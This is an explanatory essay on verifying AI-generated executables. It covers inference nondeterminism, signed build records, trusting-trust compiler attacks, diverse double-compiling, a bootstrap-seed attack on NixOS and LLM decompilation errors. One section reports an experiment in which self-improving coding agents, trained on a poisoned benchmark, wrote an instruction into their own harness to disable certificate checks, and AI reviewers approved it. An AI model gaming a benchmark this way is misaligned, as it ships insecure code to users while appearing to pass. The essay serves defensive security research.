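A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

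Computers round numbers after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives an example: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gave the same bits every time. Rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, a common explanation for unpredictable LLM output, therefore can't fully explain it.

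The variation comes mostly from other people's requests. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its arithmetic routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order that is fast for the current batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at different times. Willison quotes the lab as saying that ordinary processors have this problem too.

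The differences are tiny and usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Suiche reports that in the lab's test, a model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt a thousand times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. While the alternatives in an essay may be two wordings of the same thought, a single different byte in machine code can change what the program does, as with `9c` and `92` in `may_withdraw`.

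The lab fixed this by writing "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all thousand answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% with the lab's own version, and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, built the kernels into their software.

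The slowdown on a shared server is larger than those averages. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if a single request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, and throughput falls by 56%. It proposes generating tokens at full speed, rechecking them in a repeatable way and going back when one is wrong, which mainly slows the requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (August 2026) keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of the batches by padding them. On three large models, its throughput was between 15% and 324% higher than that of batch-invariant inference, with the same guarantee.

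Variation can also come from outside the kernels. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may split a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or guess several tokens ahead and check them afterwards. Any of these can change the kernels' inputs, so the guarantee has to cover the whole inference system.

If a company will run a program for years, it matters little that generating it takes 50% longer in repeatable mode. But the producer has to choose that mode beforehand. If an ordinary busy server generated the executable, there will normally be no record of which other requests were in the batch, and a later run in repeatable mode may give a different program even though everyone was honest. The evaluator can still try a weaker test by feeding the recorded answer through the model in one pass and checking that every token had the highest score or came very close.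 This would expose most substitutions, but it would miss a forgery that changed only tokens whose scores were nearly tied.

### Signed records when nobody can repeat the work

If nobody can repeat the generation, the evaluator has to rely on a record made at the time. Two open standards cover such records for ordinary builds. in-toto defines a format for signed statements that identify a file by its hash and describe how it was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the description of a build should contain, such as the source, the build instructions and the system that ran them, and grades how hard the record is to forge. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, and level 3 also requires that the build steps cannot access the signing key.

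Neither standard was designed for AI models, but the rows of the table above fit into such a record. Level 3 matters more for a coding agent than for a compiler because an agent that can run commands on the machine where the signing key is stored could sign a false account of its own work. A separate system should therefore do the logging and signing.

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company's build system was producing an update, which the company then signed and shipped. A record from that system would have looked honest, but it would have named the legitimate source code as the source of the compromised executable. With XZ, a record that named the tarball as the input would have been accurate but useless, because the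 malicious code was already in the tarball.

More signers help if each has done the work independently. Lila, described by Malka and Engelen, collects signed records from anyone who builds a Nix package. Each record ties the hash of the recipe to the hashes of the output files, so one dishonest builder's record will differ from the others. Lila had gathered more than 150,000 reports by January 2026. When only the provider can run a generation, the only possible signer is the party being checked.

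The provider can at least make it hard to rewrite the record later. In a message that Reproducible Builds quotes, Colin Winter observes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but not in a form that lets outsiders verify that nobody has altered them. If the provider published a hash of the log on the day the executable was generated, in a public register that nobody can edit, outsiders could check that the log had not changed since. The hash would not show that the log was accurate when the provider wrote it.

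### When the input includes the weights

Suppose the provider recorded every input, an independent laboratory repeated the generation, and the hashes match. This rules out a swapped file. It also rules out a special version for one customer, unless the recorded prompt contains instructions to make one. If the program later turns out to be harmful, investigators can trace the other programs that the same model generated, so they know which ones to recall.

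With an ordinary build, the evaluator could now read the source. Here, the evaluator can read only the prompt and the log, but the program's details came from the model's weights. Those are billions of numbers that no reviewer can check line by line, like XZ's test files but on a vastly larger scale. If someone had trained the model to add a backdoor whenever a prompt mentions a bank, every faithful repetition would reproduce the backdoor, and all the hashes would match.

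## Ruling out compromised build tools and models

Rerunning a build tool or model can't expose a compromise that does the same damage every time. Compilers have had this problem for more than fifty years, and a good test for it exists. The test compares bytes, so it is of little use for AI models.

### An attack with no trace in the source

Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, were the first to describe the problem publicly. They were US Air Force officers testing Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Recompiling a system from source normally removes any backdoor in its machine code, so an attacker would do better to tamper with the compiler. The tampered compiler could add the backdoor each time it compiled the core of Multics. Because it was written in the language it compiled, it could also pass on the tampering when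 compiling new versions of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost about five times as much as their simpler attacks, a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service.

Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler, but they planted a simpler, disarmed backdoor in the copy of Multics under development at MIT. As they recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), the manufacturer then shipped the backdoor to the Pentagon. They had hinted at it in their earlier report, but nobody found it until about a year after the report was published.

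Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the idea and carried it out. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless example. C programmers write the vertical tab, an invisible character with the number 11, as `\v`. To add `\v` to a compiler that lacks it, somebody writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears anywhere in the source, but the new executable contains it and passes it on to every compiler it builds.

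Thompson hid two additions in the C compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept an extra password. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the compiled result. Thompson compiled this version once and then deleted the additions from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with that compiler got another compiler containing both additions.

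Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. In the online notes *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi writes that somebody did get suspicious, because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. If that is right, a more careful attacker would have avoided the mistake that gave the attack away.

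The attack depends on the infected compiler recognising its own source, so a large enough rewrite of that source can end the infection. But an attacker can include several triggers so that some still work after the rewrite.

### Building the compiler with a second compiler

Henry Spencer suggested a test for such infections in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, s its published source, and T a second compiler from a different origin. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results when compiler X compiles s. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

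1. Check that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) = A.
2. Compile the source with the second compiler: B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compile the same source again with the result: B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, byte for byte.

The bytes of B₁ and A will almost certainly differ, because T generates different machine code. But if A is honest, A and B₁ both do what s prescribes, so they turn the same input into the same output. In step 3, B₁ gets the same input that produced A, so B₂ should equal A.

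If A is infected, B₁ is still clean, because A was not used to make it. B₁ then compiles s without the implant, so B₂ differs from A. The self-reproduction check alone would have missed the infection, since an infected compiler can also reproduce itself. That check catches timestamps and other ordinary variation before they interfere with the comparison between A and B₂.

If an older version of the compiler built A, the evaluator compiles the older source in step 2 and the current source in step 3.

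Wheeler states four assumptions:

- Neither T, nor the machines, nor the comparison program contains an implant that would affect this test in the same way as one in A. The evaluator also needs a trustworthy way of obtaining A and s.
- T gives every construct in s the same meaning as A does, including any non-standard extensions of the language.
- The evaluator uses the same options, libraries and other inputs that shaped the original executable.
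- The compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

Under these assumptions, a match shows that A corresponds to s. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), contains a formal proof of this. As with a reproducible build, a match does not show that s is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source.

A mismatch shows only that A contains something its source doesn't account for, or that one of the assumptions is false. The evaluator then has to find out whether the cause is an attack, a bug that reproduces itself, or a build that isn't reproducible.

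T can be slow, lack most features, or even contain backdoors aimed at other programs. A mistake in T will usually cause a false alarm, because a false pass would require B₂ to contain exactly the bytes that the attacker put into A. Wheeler suggests using a compiler that predates A, one for a different processor, or one that its owner has never published. The evaluator can also have a new compiler written, since T only has to compile one program. AI has made this option much cheaper, as Carlini's C compiler shows. Ideally, T should not have been built with any version of A, which could have infected it.

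Double-compiling forces an attacker to subvert both T and A. If an organisation with a trustworthy T compiled everything with it and stopped using A, compiling would be slow and an attacker would have to subvert only T.

An attacker who manages that will pass the test, as De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*. They add that a verified compiler, whose design has been proved correct, gives no guarantee if somebody has tampered with its executable. Their tool, Charon, needs no second compiler. It computes one number from the source and another from the compiled code, giving each symbol a code and each position a prime number. If the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, then a + b becomes 2<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> × 5<sup>7</sup> = 33,750,000. Extra or reordered instructions change the number. So far Charon handles only a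 subset of C without pointer arithmetic. It also relies on translating each construct in a fixed way, which probably rules out most of the optimisation people expect from a compiler.

A match for one release is little evidence that the next is clean. In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, an attacker adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If version 2 built version 3, version 3 may be infected even though its source is clean. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test for every release, or at least regularly. Users don't all have to run the test themselves, because an organisation they trust can run it and publish the hash of each compiler that passes.

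### One altered tool in NixOS

Programs other than compilers also handle an executable before it reaches the user. A Linux distribution can't compile its first compiler without already having one, so it starts from a bootstrap seed, a small set of ready-made executables. The seed for NixOS contains about twenty programs. The build system uses them to compile new tools from source, then uses each stage's tools to compile the next, until the final toolchain no longer refers to the seed. One of the seed programs, `strip`, removes names and other unneeded information from finished executables without reading or writing source code.

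In July 2026, Malka and colleagues replaced one program in the seed, `strip`, with an altered copy, leaving all source code and build instructions unchanged. The altered `strip` made each executable it processed print a harmless line of text at startup. Each time NixOS rebuilds `strip`, an older copy processes the new one, so the alteration passed from copy to copy.

The team then built the distribution's graphical installer and ran the programs in it. Of the 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed the marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn off `strip`. The affected programs were written in C, C++, Rust, Go and other languages, a wider range than a tampered C compiler would have affected directly. Every package built normally, and the functional tests, which run desktop programs and install NixOS from scratch in a virtual machine,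 all passed.

An attacker would need to get one altered file into the seed, perhaps by breaking into the system that publishes it or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new version. The prototype works on PC processors and depends on how NixOS builds its packages, so other distributions may not be vulnerable in the same way. The team deliberately made the marker easy to see, but a real attacker could infect only new copies of `strip` for years and change nothing else until the intended target appeared. Malka and colleagues also examined close to forty other tools in the bootstrap and found one, `patchelf`, that could carry the attack in the same way, and two file-copying tools that might.

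Reproducible builds do not expose the alteration, because every builder starts from the same seed.

The usual form of double-compiling misses it too. Suppose an evaluator tests the NixOS C compiler with an independent compiler T. The same altered `strip` processes both A and B₂ and adds the same bytes to each, so the two files match and the evaluator wrongly clears the compiler.

Wheeler anticipated this kind of problem in 2005. The evaluator can let A stand for every suspect component, up to all the software on the machine, and rebuild them all on a different system. That would have detected the altered `strip`, provided the second system's tools did not come from the same seed. But this takes far more work than testing one compiler, and the evaluator has to think of including `strip`.

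### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Shrinking the binary seed until a person can read it is safer. Malka and colleagues point to Guix, another Linux distribution, which has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes and builds its whole toolchain from source, starting from that seed.

A seed this small does little more than read pairs of hexadecimal digits, like the `31 c0` at the start of `may_withdraw`, and write the corresponding bytes to a file. A programmer can write a slightly better tool as hexadecimal text, with a comment beside each instruction, and use the seed to turn the text into an executable. The new tool might accept names for places in a program, so that the programmer no longer has to count bytes.

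The next tools are a simple assembler and then a compiler for a small part of C. Each tool is used to build a more capable one, until a compiler can build an old version of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. The old GCC is then used to build a newer one. People can review the source text of every tool after the seed.

This removes the vulnerability that Malka and colleagues exploited, because the seed contains no prebuilt `strip` to alter. The first copy of `strip` is built from readable source, using tools that were also built from readable source. An attacker could still tamper with the seed, but it is only a few dozen times as long as `may_withdraw`, so someone who knows machine code can check every instruction.

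The two methods also work together. In *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) built the OCaml compiler without any existing OCaml executable by stacking several simple implementations. They then used it as the second compiler in a double-compiling test. The test exactly reproduced the official OCaml 4.07 bootstrap executable, which ruled out a trusting-trust attack in that file.

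A tiny seed doesn't make the rest of the chain trustworthy by itself, because someone still has to read the source of every tool above it. Even then, malicious code can be hidden in a public repository, as it was in the XZ backdoor. The processor and the operating system's kernel must also be trusted, because the seed runs on them. Thompson warned that his compiler backdoor would also work in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

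### When a coding agent builds its successor

No such seed exists for a language model, because an evaluator has no readable source from which to compile its weights. But a coding agent's harness, the instructions and tools around the model, is readable. Some experimental agents rewrite their own harness. They attempt benchmark tasks, diagnose what went wrong, change their instructions or tools, and try again.

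An agent like this resembles a compiler that builds its own successor. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether such an agent could pick up a flaw and pass it on. The attacker in their experiment could only supply the benchmark and could not directly alter the agent or the model.

The benchmark's five tasks required small programs that fetch data from web servers over an encrypted connection. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program should refuse a certificate that no recognised authority has signed. All the servers in the poisoned benchmark had such certificates, so a program could pass only by turning off the check. Without the check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the server and read or change the data.

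After each agent had gone through 4 to 12 rounds of self-improvement, Roesner and Kohno gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of the tasks called for switching off the check. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 programs switched it off anyway.

| Agent | Model | Unsafe programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in the only run |
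| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark, with valid certificates, wrote no unsafe programs at all.

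The researchers had to rewrite one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's built-in prompts before the agent would produce the kind of tool the attack required, because the original prompt discourages improvements that only suit a particular benchmark. An outside attacker could not have made this change. SICA and Hyperagents have more open-ended prompts, and the attack worked without changes to them.

SICA also has three AI reviewers that look at every proposed change. With Qwen3.5, all three endorsed switching the check off everywhere. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a correction, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the bad instruction survived because it was what passed the benchmark. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer told to veto anything insecure, that reviewer approved the change in the first round and blocked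 it in the second.

The flaw was hard to remove. After one infected agent of each type continued on the clean benchmark, 28 to 30 of its 30 programs were still unsafe. With a general security benchmark, 27 to 30 were. Only a benchmark aimed at this flaw had much effect, reducing the count to zero for SICA and Hyperagents and to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction.

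The attack worked best with the kind of flaw that programmers often write anyway and that breaks nothing visible. Another such flaw was skipping the signature check on login tokens, and the agents wrote that unsafe code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 cases. Attempts to make the agents insert a backdoor that would hand over data when given a secret keyword mostly failed. Every task in these benchmarks was poisoned, and Roesner and Kohno did not test whether a few bad tasks among hundreds would be enough. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and today's models may resist the attack better.

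Unlike Thompson's, the infection also left evidence that people can read, because the bad instruction was in the agent's harness in plain English or Python. If a self-modifying agent produced an executable, the evaluator should therefore ask for the harness as it was when the agent produced it, and for the benchmarks that shaped that harness. A record of only the prompt and the weights would not include such an instruction.

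### Comparing several models

Double-compiling does not carry over to checking one model with a second. It works because s determines every byte that an honest compiler must output. A prompt doesn't determine a program this precisely. For `may_withdraw`, one model might compare the amount with 501 and another with 500, and both could be right. Two models will practically never emit identical bytes for a sizeable program, so a mismatch is not evidence of sabotage.

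An evaluator also cannot double-compile the model itself. The closest thing it has to source code is its training data and training program. Rebuilding the weights from these would require repeating the entire training run with exactly the same arithmetic, and the evaluator would still have to inspect the data.

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes comparing likelihoods instead of bytes. Several models each write a candidate program for the same request. Every other model then scores the candidate by how probable it finds each token w, given the tokens before it:

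L = (log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)) ÷ n

The system averages each candidate program's L over the models that didn't write it and keeps the candidate with the highest average. If one compromised model inserts something strange into its program, the others should assign it a low probability, and the system should choose a different program.

McDanel gives no experimental results and names two conditions. The models must not share the same hidden flaw, and the malicious part must be large compared with the whole program. The second condition is a serious limitation. Suppose a backdoor has 20 tokens, each with a log-probability 5 lower than ordinary code. In a function of 200 tokens, this lowers L by 0.5, which may stand out. In a program of 20,000 tokens, it lowers L by 0.005, and ordinary differences in style would hide it. An evaluator could look at the least likely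 passages instead of the average, but a flaw that programmers often write, such as switching off a certificate check, may not be unlikely enough to stand out.

The remaining option is to compare behaviour. The evaluator can have two models write a program to the same specification, run both programs on many inputs and investigate every difference. Engineers have long used a similar method, N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run side by side and the system uses the majority output. This method assumes that programs written independently by different people also fail independently.

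John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, in an experiment that Wheeler's dissertation summarises. Different developers wrote programs to one specification, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too than if their failures had been independent. Some parts of a specification are harder than others, and several developers get them wrong.

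Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program has a 10% chance of failing independently of the other, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often, and comparing the programs' answers won't reveal the failures if the wrong answers agree.

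Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine double-compiling, because only one input matters, the compiler's source, and the evaluator is looking for a deliberate change that two compilers are unlikely to share by accident. But two generated programs have to agree on every input they may receive, and they may contain the same mistakes.

Models from different companies can make the same mistake. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, SICA disabled the certificate check in all 30 programs with Qwen3.5 and all 30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who compared how the two sets of programs handled a bad certificate would have found no difference. Both models were responding to the same poisoned benchmark, so the result doesn't show how often they make the same mistakes without an attack. But developers draw on much of the same public material, and an attacker who poisons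 it may affect several models at once.

Even an honest second model is little help against a secret trigger, because the two programs behave differently only when the trigger occurs, and the evaluator's tests are very unlikely to include it. In contrast, the byte comparison reveals an implant in a compiler even if nothing has triggered it.

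## Recovering readable code from the executable

Since comparing generated programs can miss a backdoor, an evaluator may want to read the code instead. For an executable without trustworthy source, this usually requires a decompiler, which translates machine code into high-level code. The evaluator then has to establish that the recovered code behaves the same way as the executable. AI models have made decompiled code much more readable, but errors in it are now harder to notice.

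### From twelve bytes back to a function

A decompiler goes through roughly the steps of a compiler in reverse. `may_withdraw` is a good example because we already know the right answer. Its bytes are `31 c0 81 ff f5 01 00 00 0f 9c c0 c3`.

The decompiler first has to find the instructions. On a PC processor these are between one and fifteen bytes long, and nothing in the file marks where one ends. A disassembler that starts one byte late gets this:

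```
c0 81 ff f5 01 00 00    rol  byte [rcx+0x1f5ff], 0    ; rotate a byte in memory by 0 places
0f 9c c0                setl al                       ; if "less than", make the result 1
c3                      ret                           ; go back to the caller
```

All three instructions are valid, but the comparison with 501 has disappeared. The disassembler is correctly aligned again by the second instruction, so the mistake leaves little evidence. It typically happens when the tool decodes data stored among the instructions, such as a table of addresses, as code. The usual signs are instructions that make no sense together and jumps into the middle of another instruction.

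Starting from known entry points and following every call and jump is safer, but it misses functions that nothing visibly calls. No algorithm can always find all the code. In *Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly*, Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran (2024) noticed missing functions when other code contained addresses that their tool had not disassembled. They added those addresses to the entry points and reran the tool, which they never had to do more than twice.

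Next, the decompiler rebuilds the control flow. It groups the instructions into blocks that always run from beginning to end, and works out which block can follow which. `may_withdraw` has only one block. Computed jumps, whose destination is in a register, are the hard case. Compilers often produce them when a program chooses among many cases by looking up the destination in a table. To list the destinations, the decompiler searches backwards for the comparison that limits the table index and calculates the address for every index that passes. If it can't find the limit, it may leave some destinations out. The code at those addresses is then either missing from the output or appears as a fragment that no path leads to. An attacker could use this to keep a backdoor out of the code that the evaluator reads. Ethereum bytecode reduces the problem because a jump there can land only on an instruction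 that marks a permitted destination.

The third step is lifting, which translates the machine instructions into an intermediate representation. *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* (2019) uses one with just two kinds of value, fixed-size numbers and memory, and three kinds of instruction: assignments, jumps and conditionals. That is enough to express what programs for PC and ARM processors do. In a similar style, the comparison in `may_withdraw` becomes:

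```
difference := edi - 501
negative   := difference < 0
overflow   := the true difference does not fit in a signed 32-bit number
al         := 1 if negative ≠ overflow, else 0
```

The processor's `cmp` instruction records `negative` and `overflow` as one-bit flags, and `setl` reads them. If the lifter's programmer forgot about overflow, the lifted code would be right for every amount except the 501 lowest negative numbers, where the subtraction wraps around to a positive result. A random test would hit one of those about once in 8.6 million tries, and nothing in the output would look odd.

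The decompiler then turns registers and memory locations into variables and infers their types. By convention, `edi` holds a function's first argument, and `setl` compares signed numbers, so the amount is probably a signed 32-bit integer. The result could be an integer or a true-or-false value. When a number falls within the program's address range, no algorithm can always determine whether it is an address. A wrong type often shows up as strange conversions or arithmetic on addresses, but an invented type that fits the bytes shows no sign of being wrong.

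Finally, the tool arranges the blocks into loops and conditions and writes out high-level code, with a `goto` wherever the blocks don't fit a tidier structure. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, would produce something like this:

```c
bool FUN_00101140(int param_1) {
    return param_1 < 0x1f5;
}
```

This is correct, since `0x1f5` is 501 in hexadecimal, but it contains no reference to money. A language model might make the code easier to read by calling the function `is_valid_index` and adding a comment that the table has 501 entries, but the name and the explanation would be made up.

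### Checking the lifter

Any analysis of lifted code depends on the lifter being right, and people who have checked lifters have found many bugs. The simplest check is to run an instruction on a real processor, run the lifted version on the same inputs, and compare the registers, flags and memory afterwards. However, random inputs rarely reach cases like the 501 amounts above. Comparing several lifters with each other doesn't require a processor, but it misses any mistake they all share.

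A solver can check a translation on every input at once. In *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters* (2020), Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues used one to check McSema, a mature open-source lifter that translates PC machine code into LLVM IR, the Clang compiler's intermediate representation. For each machine instruction, they derived one formula for what the instruction does and another for what McSema's translation does. The solver then searched for an input on which the two differ. If none exists, the translation is correct for all inputs. If one does, the solver returns it.

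McSema mistranslated 29 of the 1,349 instruction variants that could be checked, and its developers confirmed all 29 errors. One of these instructions adds two registers and swaps values between them, and McSema's translation failed only when both operands were the same register. The translation of another compared 64 bits instead of 32.

To check whole functions, Dasgupta and colleagues built a very simple second lifter that joins the checked translations together. They simplified its output and McSema's with the same compiler passes, then tested whether the results had the same structure. The structures matched for 2,254 of 2,348 functions, or 96%. That total excludes 714 functions that use floating-point numbers, which their formal description of LLVM IR did not cover. Including them lowers the share to 74%. The check also relies on the second lifter, the simplification and the disassembly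 being correct.

Other approaches avoid hand-written translations. In *Lift off*, Lam (2023) derived them from a formal description of ARM processors. *Accurate and Extensible Symbolic Execution of Binary Code* (2024) presents a way to analyse programs directly from such a description, without a lifter. The description then becomes part of the trusted base, but people can test it separately and share it between tools.

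The strongest check is to have the lifter produce a proof that each translation is correct, and have a proof assistant verify that proof. A bug in the lifter can make the proof fail, but it can't cause a wrong translation to be accepted. HolBA, described in *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (2025), works this way. Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran generate similar theorems for x86-64 programs in *Formally Verified Big Step Semantics out of x86-64 Binaries*, using a formal model of 1,625 instructions.

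Researchers have applied such methods to real software, but it takes a lot of work. Tahat (2019), in *Scalable Translation Validation of Unverified Legacy OS Code*, reports translating 370 functions from Linux and Google's Zircon operating system into a proof assistant's language and verifying the translation with hundreds of thousands of automatic proofs and tests, which took 27.5 person-months to develop. Verbeek, Bockenek and Fu (2022), in *Formally Verified Lifting of C-compiled x86-64 Binaries*, covered about 400,000 instructions of Xen, a program that runs virtual machines. Their lifted code may include paths that the program can never take, but it must include every path the program can take, which suits a search for backdoors.

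Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran (2024) built a tool that turns an executable into assembly code with names in place of fixed addresses, which an ordinary assembler turns back into an executable. A proof assistant then checks, block by block, that the original and rebuilt programs do the same thing. The researchers tried this on 16 programs, including `gzip`, `tar` and `wget`, with 351,246 instructions in total, or 237,695 without the largest program, `ssh`. All the rebuilt programs worked except `ssh`, which behaved differently in some cases where it should have printed an error. Checking a program of 20,000 instructions takes about four hours.

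The method is for programs compiled from valid C, and the proof covers only the blocks that Ghidra finds. The output is still assembly, so it is hardly easier to read than the original. Verbeek and colleagues chose assembly because it is close to machine code. They considered it an open problem to validate a translation into LLVM IR, which is further away. A related tool, FoxDec, produces C that should behave exactly as the executable does, but it works only for some x86-64 binaries (Verbeek, Olivier and Ravindran, *Sound C Code Decompilation for a Subset of x86-64 Binaries*). At present, an evaluator usually has to choose between recovered code that is easy to read and recovered code that comes with a proof.

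### Fluent code that is wrong

Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, give a good example of what a language model can get wrong. A short C function splits a number into two factors, for instance to lay out items in a grid. It tries 1, 2, 3 and so on as the first factor, divides to get the second, and stops when both of these conditions hold:

- the first factor is at least as large as the second;
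- the two multiply to the original number.

Ghidra's version was correct but ugly, with a `goto` and names such as `iVar2`. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced a neat loop that omitted the second condition. For 12, the original and the model's version both give 4 and 3. For 10, the original gives 5 and 2, but the model's version gives 3 and 3, which multiply to 9. Someone reading only the model's version would have no reason to suspect a missing condition.

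A better model's version behaved correctly but included a different invented detail, that the function computes the columns and rows of an image with a given area. The original code stores its results in a plain array and contains no reference to images. The bytes fit both versions because an array of two integers and a record with two integer fields can compile to the same instructions.

A missing condition is particularly serious when an evaluator is looking for a backdoor. A language model tends to write the code that most programs of that kind contain, and few programs contain a comparison with one secret account number. The model might omit the comparison or turn it into something that looks like ordinary error handling. Shypula and colleagues make no claims about malicious code, which is probably rare in the public software they used for training.

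### How often language models get it right

*SoK*, from October 2026, has the broadest measurements. Its team compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five optimisation settings, with and without the names that compilers can leave in a file. They then ran eight decompilation methods on the resulting 45,000 samples. The table shows the average results for five of these methods.

| Method | Input to the model | Recompiles with the right interface | Also passes the tests | Recompiles to the same bytes |
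|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| SK2Decompile | Ghidra's output | 53% | 33% | 19% |
| FidelityGPT | Ghidra's output | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 42% | 26% | 14% |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Agent4Decompile probably does best because it compiles and runs its own output and uses the errors to correct it. Among the methods that start from Ghidra's output, it also produces some of the least readable code. When a model repairs code until it compiles, it tends to add defensive code that wasn't in the original.

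These figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT can work with any model, but *SoK* ran them with Gemma 4, a fairly small open model with 31 billion parameters. However, the test was easy in some ways. The functions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and the methods could use information about how other code calls each function. Zhu and Zhang (2026) point out in *ATLAS* that someone who has only the executable may have neither that information nor any tests.

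Optimisation makes recovery harder. Agent4Decompile's code passed the tests for 64% of unoptimised functions but only 54% at the highest optimisation setting. Exact byte matches, however, rose from 10% without optimisation to between 24% and 28% with it. An unoptimised executable follows the source closely, so a different choice of temporary variables changes the bytes, whereas an optimising compiler removes many such differences. A low match rate on unoptimised code may therefore reflect differences in how the model wrote the functions rather than errors in what the functions do.

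The models also depend heavily on the conventional decompiler. In a smaller test on 50 optimised functions, Gemma 4 recovered working code for 6% of them from the raw bytes, 16% from assembly and 44% from Ghidra's output. The model's version is therefore likely to omit any block that Ghidra misses.

Results are much worse for languages other than C. The team had Claude Fable 5.1 translate the 50 functions into five other languages and checked that the translations worked. They then compiled the translations and had Gemma 4 recover readable code from each compiled function, with one round of compiler feedback. The table shows how often the recovered code passed the tests.

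| Original language | Recovered in the same language | Recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | – |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Most of the recovered C++ and Rust code compiled but had the wrong interface, so the test program couldn't call it. Some of its internal logic may have been correct. The recovered Fortran code usually ran but gave wrong answers. Go and Rust executables also contain code for memory management or bounds checks, which the model failed to separate from the program's own logic. These tools are likely to perform far worse on an executable compiled from Rust, as Bun's now is, than the headline figures suggest.

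Decaf, from May 2026, shows how much an automatic check can help. The system has a model write 32 candidate versions of each function from Ghidra's output. It compiles them, discards those that fail, and picks one whose bytes match the original. If none matches, a second model compares the disassembled candidates with the original and picks the one most likely to be equivalent. On optimised C functions without names, a single attempt passed the tests 59.1% of the time and matched the bytes 38.0% of the time. With 32 attempts and this selection, the figures rose to 83.9% and 70.9%.

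Ghidra's raw output passed the tests for only 34.2% of the functions, mostly because it didn't compile. When Shypula and colleagues wrote an exporter that added the missing declarations, this rose to 80.3%, nearly as high as the language model's rate. So the language model mainly improved readability, though it also produced many more exact matches.

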